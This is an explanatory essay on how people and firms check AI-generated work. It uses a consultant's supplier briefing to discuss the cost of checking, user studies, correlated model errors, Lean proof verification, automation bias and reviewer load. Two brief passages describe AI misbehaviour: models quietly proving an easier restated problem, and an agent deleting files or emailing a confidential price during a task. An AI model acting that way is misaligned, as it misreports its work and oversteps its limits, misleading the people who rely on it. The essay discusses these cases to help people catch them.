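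People may click few references even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%, yet their satisfaction with most systems was above four out of five. Twelve students are too few to support a general figure, and they had little reason to work hard. A student who already knows why leaves change colour doesn't need to open a source. Hover and click rates also don't capture students who read a website's name and considered it reliable.

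*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a larger experiment that recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers and whether they ended up with the right ones. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Their existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, affected the decision to check more than the features of the answer did.

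This appears to conflict with Pyae, and recorded behaviour deserves more weight than a single survey question. But the experiment was unusual in that participants earned ten pence for each of the six questions, so the stakes never varied and they had little reason to check some answers and skip others. At work the stakes vary enormously, so neither always checking nor never checking makes sense. Someone who checks everything spends $10 checking the background remark to save 90 cents, and someone who never checks gives up $350 by not checking the price.

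Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly manner, although friendliness is not evidence about p. They also found that searching the web did not predict more correct answers, which suggests that d can be well below 0.9 for people who make an effort but search badly.

### Knowing when to stop

In an essay on the Kansas Press Association's website, *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh divides the verification burden into cognitive load, time and motivation. The cognitive load comes from not knowing what to look for. A person writing a briefing can usually tell when it is finished or at least good enough, but a person checking one does not know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this to airport security, where inspectors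 miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect to find nothing.

Finding an error adds to the time that checking takes. The analyst who discovers that the price is wrong has to correct it, correct the totals that depend on it and then check those totals. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required. It is also harder to feel motivated to check than to write, because writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking, even if worthwhile, may only show that everything was already right.

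In principle, the analyst can use the formula to decide when to stop checking. Each check that finds nothing lowers the chance that the claim is wrong, so the next check is worth less. The chance that the price is wrong starts at 2%, and a check misses an error one time in ten. After one clean check, the chance is therefore (0.02 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.02 × 0.9), or about 0.2%. A second check of the same quality saves about $37 on average, which is still more than its $10 cost. After two clean checks, the chance is about 0.02%, and a third check would save only $3.67 on average. The analyst should therefore check the price twice and stop.

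This calculation only works if the second check can catch what the first one missed. Reading the same price list again will not reveal that the list is out of date. The calculation also depends on p and d, which the analyst has to guess, so the exact stopping point is less certain than it looks. Still, it shows that one clean check is not always enough, and that if he insisted on certainty, he would keep checking long after it was worth the time.

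In practice, people may stop for other reasons. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes research by Ackerman in which the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less confident they needed to be to accept an answer. The paper also suggests that the effort of evaluating AI output might discourage people from doing it properly. If so, people will demand the least proof for the claims that are hardest to check, however important those claims are. The analyst can limit the damage by checking claims in order of expected saving per minute, so that the ones left when he gets tired or runs out of time are those like the factory move. If he instead checks the ten pages in order, the last page gets whatever attention he has left.

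### How much time checking takes

Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves. Suppose the analyst would need ten hours to write the briefing himself, and with AI he has a draft in one. Checking all 50 claims brings the total to nine hours and 20 minutes, so he has saved 40 minutes. If only 12 claims are worth checking, the total is three hours. (The comparison is a little unfair to the analyst, who would have looked up many of the facts in order to write them down, and so would have done part of the checking along the way.)

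There is surprisingly little good evidence on how much effort checking takes. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people said that evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where the question applied, and more effort in 16%. But some participants confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task, and some may have reported less effort because they checked less.

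The best-known measurements come from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

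This trial does not quite show that checking cancels out the benefits of AI, though people often cite it as proof. Screen recordings showed that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when AI was allowed. Without that time, the tasks would still have taken roughly 8% longer than without AI. Becker and colleagues found evidence for several other causes, such as the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now many generations old, so the 19% figure is best treated as a historical result.

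METR started a follow-up trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

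METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The published figures are for whole tasks, so they do not show how much time developers spent checking.

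The gap between how fast developers in the first trial thought they were and how fast they actually were may matter more for the analyst than the slowdown itself. If experienced developers could be wrong about whether a tool had made them faster, his impression of how long checking takes may be wrong too. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that even these are too high, partly because its own staff, who know about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The consulting firm could get a better value for c by asking the analyst to record when each check starts and ends for a few weeks. If he also recorded whether each check found anything, he would have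 a first estimate of p.

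## Checking an output against independent evidence

The analyst has decided that the certificate is worth checking. The draft reads, "The supplier holds safety certificate 4471, valid until 2028, so the client can legally use its pumps", and a footnote links to a copy of the certificate on the supplier's website. He can ask four questions about this sentence:

1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
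3. Is it sound and current?
4. Does the conclusion follow?

Each question usually takes more time and knowledge than the one before, so it makes sense to ask them in this order and stop at the first "no".

### The four questions applied to one claim

The analyst starts by opening the link and finds that the certificate exists. If the link had led nowhere and the certifier had no record of number 4471, the analyst could have concluded that the tool had probably made the certificate up. This step takes about a minute and catches invented sources, such as the non-existent court cases that some lawyers have cited.

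He then reads the certificate to check for errors that a working link would not rule out. A real certificate could belong to another company with a similar name, or 2028 could be the date of the next inspection. This one belongs to the right company and gives 2028 as its expiry date.

A document cannot show what happened after it was issued, so the analyst has to look beyond the cited certificate to find out whether it is still current. The certifier's public register shows that the supplier missed an annual inspection and that its certificate lapsed last year. The claim is false, although the source is real and the tool copied the date correctly. If the analyst had stopped after reading the certificate, he would have passed the error on to the client.

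Even if every fact is right, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose the supplier had passed its inspection, but the certificate covered only pumps made at its old factory. The client would be buying pumps from the new one and might not be able to use them legally. (The background remark about when the supplier moved, which seemed hardly worth checking, would suddenly matter a great deal.)

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives lawyers a different check for each kind of error. A lookup tool catches a case that does not exist, and a careful read catches a real case that does not support the point. A citator, a database of what later courts did with each case, shows whether a court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will catch a weak argument, such as a needless concession. The nonprofit Free Law Project, which published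 the guide, offers a service that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. The first check then takes almost no effort, but a brief that passes it may still contain the other errors, which are harder to catch.

People can easily forget to check whether a research paper is still sound. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the study had been cited hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it. Anyone who looked it up before then would have found a real paper that did report "large positive" effects. AI tools can miss retractions too. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, using the older model GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

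### Where to look for evidence

Verifying an output requires evidence that does not share its mistakes. A copy of a certificate on a supplier's website is independent of the AI tool but not of the supplier, which has a reason to leave an old certificate online. The certifier's register is independent of both. Primary documents such as registers, court records and signed contracts are usually the best evidence for a specific fact, as long as the version used is current.

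An ordinary web search is good for finding out whether something exists and whether anything has happened to it since, but it is weaker as confirmation. Ten trade websites may all give the 2028 date because they copied the same press release, in which case they count as one source. The summary at the top of the results page may itself be AI output.

A knowledgeable person is most useful for judging whether a source is sound and whether a conclusion follows. The register is a better source than an engineer's memory for the date this certificate expires. But an engineer who buys pumps knows that certificates can lapse after a missed inspection and may cover only one factory, so she would ask about both, while the analyst might not think to.

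The quickest way to check an output is to ask an AI model, either the same one again or a different one. This is also the least independent kind of evidence, and how useful it is depends on why models make mistakes.

### When models agree

Agreement between two models would be strong evidence that an answer is right if the models made their mistakes independently. Two such models, each right on 90% of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, would agree on a wrong answer only about once in 300 questions, so an answer they agreed on would have about a 0.4% chance of being wrong.

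Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises to about 5%. That is half the 10% risk of using one model alone, but about 12 times the risk the analyst would expect if he assumed the models' errors were independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on average, 87% of those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap presumably comes from giving weaker models a vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three models had an average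 correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Models share errors because developers train them on much of the same text, so a mistake that many websites repeat can end up in all of them. Models that search the web may also open the same page. If the analyst asks a second model about the certificate, it may well find the copy on the supplier's website and confirm the date. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer. More accurate models were also more likely to give the same wrong answer as each other, so better models may not solve the problem.

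Agreement between models is much better evidence when a mistake could take many different forms. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 16.5% of references given by only one model matched a real record, compared with 95.6% of those given by three or more. Two models are unlikely to invent the same title, so a second model can help the analyst check whether a source exists, but it is less help in checking whether the source is out of date. The choice of second model also matters. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of separately trained models from different families could pick right answers more reliably than one model asked repeatedly, up to a limit set by the errors the panel's models shared.

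Asking the same model again usually provides weaker evidence than checking an independent source. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 sampled answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Consistency was a weak positive sign that an answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect. It was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models.

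Seeing an answer repeated can still make people more confident in it. In a very small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up requests such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for the rise was seeing the same answer several times.

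The analyst will learn more from a second model if it disagrees with the first. If it gives a different expiry date, he knows that at least one of the dates is wrong and where to look. He should still check the register if the dates match.

### Showing a second model the answer

The analyst could ask the second model to confirm that the certificate runs until 2028, or give it the documents and ask whether the certificate is in force. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested a similar choice in a simulated supply chain. Six AI agents each handled one step, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and filed a report. In the faulty runs, one of the first five steps had a fault, such as a missing record, and another AI model, the auditor, had to identify the step. Arslan then kept the agents' observations unchanged but deleted the one clause in which they guessed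 where the problem had started.

When none of the agents had guessed the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases when shown their guesses and in 45.2% when not. Picking one of the five steps at random would have been right 20% of the time. When at least one agent had guessed correctly, deleting the guesses lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. These agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini. With Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, both effects were smaller but in the same direction.

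This comparison began as exploratory, because Arslan had set out to test a different hypothesis, which the data did not support. But the result held up in further tests that Arslan planned in advance. Hiding the agents' wrong guesses improved the accuracy of two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. In a simulated software project the gains were 48 and 61 points, and hiding correct guesses did no clear harm.

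The analyst should leave the draft's answer out of his question to the second model, because repeating a wrong date could do much more harm than getting the date wrong independently. If the second model works only from the documents and gets the date wrong, it will probably disagree with the draft, and the analyst will spend $10 looking the date up. If it repeats a wrong date from the draft, the client may buy pumps it cannot legally use. This reason holds even though showing the answer might improve average accuracy. On the GPT-4.1 Mini figures, hiding a guess improves average accuracy only if guesses are wrong more than about 26% of the time, and the analyst's tool is wrong much less often than that.

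### What sources and explanations do to people

People who read an AI answer also see the conclusion first. Most tools add an explanation, and many add links to sources. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 308 US adults answer eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers presented the answers with an explanation, with three clickable sources, with both or with neither, and asked participants not to search elsewhere.

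| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

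Whether people do better with sources alone or with sources and an explanation depends on how often the tool is right. Sources alone seem to work better in the table, but if Theta were right nine times in ten and people reacted in the same way, they would get 74% of answers right with both and 69% with sources alone. Showing both leads to more right answers once the tool is right more than about 57% of the time, though it also makes people miss more of the tool's errors.

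Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, against 24% for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. The 37% is also low, given that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Opening a source evidently does not guarantee that the reader will find the relevant part or believe it over the answer.

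Some of Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants accepted 70% of self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random. Looking for contradictions takes little time and needs no outside source, but finding none is only weak evidence that an answer is right, since a wrong answer can be consistent.

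Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. To check the details, one group had the full articles, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to each detail, and a third had an explanation by an AI model. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the details were wrong.

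| Supporting material | Seconds per correct judgement | All judgements correct | Wrong details caught | Right details accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the share of wrong details they caught differed greatly. That share is *d* in the formula for deciding when a check is worth doing. If there is a 2% chance that the supplier's price is wrong and the error would lose $20,000, a check saves $324 on average when *d* is 0.81 and $160 when *d* is 0.40.

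The AI explanations were close to a worst case. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each detail, but they told participants that a different AI would check the detail and explain whether it was correct. A model told to look for errors might have been more useful. The result still matters because ordinary chatbots usually give explanations that support the answer.

The best material also depended on the type of detail. For short facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three materials. For lists and summaries, they were most accurate with the full article, although its advantage over the passages was not statistically significant. The analyst can probably check a delivery time against one paragraph of the contract, but he should read the whole contract before approving a summary of the client's rights to cancel.

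### The habit of checking and the skill

Someone can check AI output often and still be bad at telling whether it is right. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students from different parts of China. While 91.6% said they verified AI output and 89.1% said they had become more efficient at using it, only 74.4% said they had become better at evaluating its accuracy.

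These percentages do not show that the students checked badly. A student who was already a good judge might not have reported any improvement, and nobody tested whether the students' checks found errors. The interviews with 18 students show more clearly what can go wrong. After receiving invented references, one student began asking the AI for a link to each paper and checking that the paper existed. This is sensible, but it answers only the first of the four questions. Another student treated agreement between different AI responses as a check. A third accepted an inaccurate answer on tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that judging AI output requires knowledge of the field. A fourth consulted authoritative sources but said, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

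Practice may help with some of this. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates in the United States over an academic year. They argue that students learn to diagnose and recover from AI failures mainly by using the tool, not through formal teaching. Chat histories are good evidence of how students respond to errors they notice, but not of how many they miss. The student with the tax question needed to know more about tax, which more practice with chatbots might not have taught.

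If the analyst knows nothing about safety certification, more searching may not help him much. His time is better spent finding someone who can tell him which register to use and what a valid certificate covers.

### Outputs a computer can check

A computer can do much of the checking for some outputs, most clearly mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

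On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, meaning a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. (Three in 722 is not the error rate of the whole release, since it counts only errors that someone found within a day.)

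When Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is a theorem. Lean's kernel could have a bug, and Xena mentions one that developers have found. But the kernel is small, and other programs can recheck an exported proof, as Lean's creator explains in a talk (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). AI-written code also needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A computer can search it for the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a missing step for now, and for extra axioms that assume what the author was supposed to prove.

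People must still judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrongly defined "prime" to cover every odd number, the statement would be true and easy to prove: 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls such a result "a theorem that is true and off target". Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent.

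A paper's Lean code may also leave out the paper's main theorem. According to a passage from Xena's post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), this is the case for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, though OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem in those cases. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The full proof may well be correct, but this Lean code is not enough to establish it.

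Lean accepted OpenAI's December 2026 proof that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning different rules for doing calculus on it. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI also claims in its papers that there are infinitely many, but the checked theorem covers only one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

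Lean therefore determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which is the hardest thing to check in the supplier briefing. A person still has to check whether the formal statement and its definitions match the claim, but that is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

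## Making human review work

The analyst has checked the claims he thought most important, and at twenty to five he sends the briefing to his manager. She needs enough time to review it, because she can look up only two claims in 20 minutes. She also needs to know the subject, because she won't ask about a missed inspection if she doesn't know that it can make a certificate lapse. She needs information from outside the draft, such as the certifier's register. Finally, she needs the authority to reject the briefing, even if the client then gets it a day late.

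Reviewers often lack some of these. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, describes workplaces where people use AI to write reports on subjects they know little about, then send them to experts for "sanity checks". They estimate that the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that now it is the other way round. These are rough figures from a commentary based partly on an industry panel, but such a shift is plausible because a 50-page report may take 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to correct. They add that some reviewers cope by letting things through, and that if overloaded experts resign, their junior replacements may trust AI more and sign off its output faster.

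### Automation bias and warnings

A reviewer with enough time and knowledge can still accept a machine's wrong suggestion when she can see the evidence against it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of fictional tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with a fairly close 60/40 split. In the third experiment, people working without the AI misclassified those ten samples 4% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw the AI's labels.

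In the first experiment, participants who had no information about the system's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples that it had mislabelled, even though they were aware that it made mistakes. They estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, slightly more than the true 17%.

The experiments also tested warnings. In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly.

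| Experiment | AI, no warning | AI, with warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| 2 (198 online participants) | about 30% | 17% | not tested |
| 3 (243 online participants) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The second and third experiments used almost the same warning, so it is hard to say why it worked in one and not the other. The average error rate across both, weighted by the number of people, was about 24% with the warning and 32% without. A warning is easy to add and probably helps a little, but people still do far worse on these samples than if they had never seen the AI's label. The wording may matter less than the paper suggests. In the first experiment, a group who read that the AI was 80% correct misclassified 20%, and the difference from the "20% wrong" group was not statistically significant.

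The warning may have a more lasting benefit. After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the 60/40 samples, compared with 15% of those who had read the warning and 6% of those who had never used it. This suggests that reviewers can learn a tool's mistakes and repeat them without it.

Automation bias may arise because accepting a suggestion takes less effort than evaluating it, or because people come to see the machine as competent and partly responsible for the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's advice in a price-classification task with 200 people. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this transparency went with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it also went with more trust in the AI's competence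 and more responsibility assigned to the AI, both of which went with more such switches. The researchers varied only the explanations, so the links between trust, responsibility and mistakes are correlations.

### Why people miss rare errors

The simulated AI was wrong one time in six. A good tool is wrong much less often, which makes each error harder to catch. Suppose the manager is suspicious of 70% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. If 30% of claims are wrong, a claim she suspects has a 75% chance of being wrong, and she soon learns to follow up her suspicions. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 6.6%, so about 14 of every 15 suspicions are false alarms. She will probably learn to ignore them, although they distinguish wrong claims from right ones as well as before.

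Ignoring it is sensible for the background remark but not for the supplier's price. With a 6.6% chance of an error, the $10 look-up saves nearly $1,200 on average. The manager does not learn this from experience, because she remembers the false alarms and may never hear about the errors she missed.

A reviewer's belief about the error rate can matter as much as the rate itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the results only suggest how people might behave. The source of the drafts had a 30% error rate. When the instructions put it at 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included a look-up and no wrong figure reached the client. Reviewers corrected the figure in all 20 cases where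 they looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from not looking.

### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment covered here on how to set up a review. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Under each table was a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions in 2020, and participants marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

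They varied three features of the task, each with two versions, and assigned participants at random to one of the eight combinations.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work after flagging an error | Mark it incorrect, or also type the right figure | With typing, people flagged fewer figures, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms |
| First three figures | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
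| Pay | Standard pay, or a chance of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

Beck and colleagues stress that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to type a correction. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. The requirement seems to have discouraged mistaken flags as well as justified ones. Whether it is worth having depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. If a false alarm means a two-minute look-up and a missed error means an unusable shipment of pumps, the manager should be able to flag a claim with a single mark and leave the correction to the analyst. Beck and colleagues also suggest having different people do the flagging and the correcting.

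The result for early errors is partly reassuring because three good figures in a row did not make people careless. But three is a short run, and more than half of the later figures were wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether reviewers would stay careful after 300 good figures.

The bonus may have failed because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already trying. The results by type of error support the second explanation, since people did worst where they needed to know the accounting rules, which a bonus could not teach them during the task. Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table the AI's figure was right, but seeing this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it.

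Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation. People with less favourable views flagged more figures, caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. This is a correlation, and four in seven of the figures in the task were wrong, which gave suspicious reviewers an advantage.

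At a realistic error rate, a sceptical reviewer may be less accurate than an enthusiastic one but still more useful. Suppose the sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of correct claims, while the enthusiast catches 65% and wrongly flags 15%. The sceptic is slightly more accurate when four claims in seven are wrong (75% against about 74%), but much less accurate when one in 50 is wrong (75% against 85%). In a 50-claim briefing with one error, the sceptic would raise about five more false alarms. If each false alarm costs $10 to look up, the sceptic is still the better reviewer whenever missing the error would cost more than about $490. This assumes that she looks up the claims she doubts rather than just deleting them.

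### Checkpoints that take more than a click

A checkpoint is a point where the software stops until a person approves the work so far. It guarantees an opportunity for review, but the person may approve without reading anything. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps researchers write literature reviews. It stops for the user to approve the search plan, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Another 22 were neutral, and 19 reported low trust.

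Islam and colleagues point out that they measured an attitude, and that some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three required ones. The result therefore does not mean that a third of users would skip the checks. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so the trust may have been justified. The clearer problem is that the design lets a user pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation.

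Islam and colleagues suggest more demanding checks at the stages where an error would do most harm, such as having the user open a cited source or confirm particular claims against it. They cite earlier research in which steps that force people to think reduced overreliance but were less popular. The experiment by Beck and colleagues gives a reason to be careful about which choice takes more effort. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, the form encourages approval. The firm could require the manager to enter the certificate's expiry date from the register before she can approve the briefing, and let her reject it with one click.

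### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the firm asks a second manager to review the briefing too, and each manager catches 70% of errors. If they judge independently, the chance that both miss an error is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second manager always defers to the first, 30% of errors still get through. If he defers half the time, 19.5% get through.

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never discuss the briefing. Suppose 80% of errors are fairly easy to spot, and each reviewer catches 85% of them. The other 20% require specialist knowledge, and each reviewer catches only 10% of those. Each still catches 70% of errors overall, but together they miss 18%, twice the 9% you would get by multiplying their individual miss rates. Nearly all the errors they both miss require specialist knowledge, so replacing one manager with an engineer would help more than adding a third manager.

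AI reviewers seem to repeat each other's criticisms more than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism of the same part of it. The overlap was 20.9% between AI reviewers, 3.4% between human reviewers and 5.1% between a human and an AI. These figures suggest that one AI reviewer can add a good deal to a human review, and that a second will add less. Low overlap does not prove that reviewers catch errors independently, since they may just care about different things.

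To keep the second review independent, the firm should give the second manager the briefing without the first manager's comments or approval, and compare their findings afterwards. This has a drawback, since the first reader's notes helped the second radiologist in the British screening programme. A reasonable compromise is for the second manager to record his own view before reading the first manager's notes.

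### More work than people can review

AI can increase the amount of work to review faster than a firm can add reviewers. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues can review before they are added) that each developer completed with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

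| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they still reviewed. On these figures, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to about 31%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These silent approvals are not always careless, because a good change may need no comment.

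Code quality showed no sign of collapse in the study by He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and follow-up fixes did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught enough of the errors, or much of the lost human review had found little of importance. These measures miss problems that take months to appear, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, so they are better evidence against a sudden drop in quality than against a gradual one. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

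He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The same applies to the consulting firm. If 12 claims in each briefing deserve a ten-minute check, the manager needs two hours per briefing. If the number of briefings doubles and she has only one hour for each, she can check six claims properly or glance at all 12. She should usually check the six with the highest expected savings and record that nobody checked the rest. Otherwise her approval will suggest to the client that she reviewed the whole briefing.

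### Agents that act over many steps

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or email. The analyst might ask one to collect the supplier's records, fill in a cost comparison and write to the certifier. A reviewer has to check what the agent did as well as what it produced, because a good spreadsheet may not show that the agent deleted an old one or emailed a confidential price.

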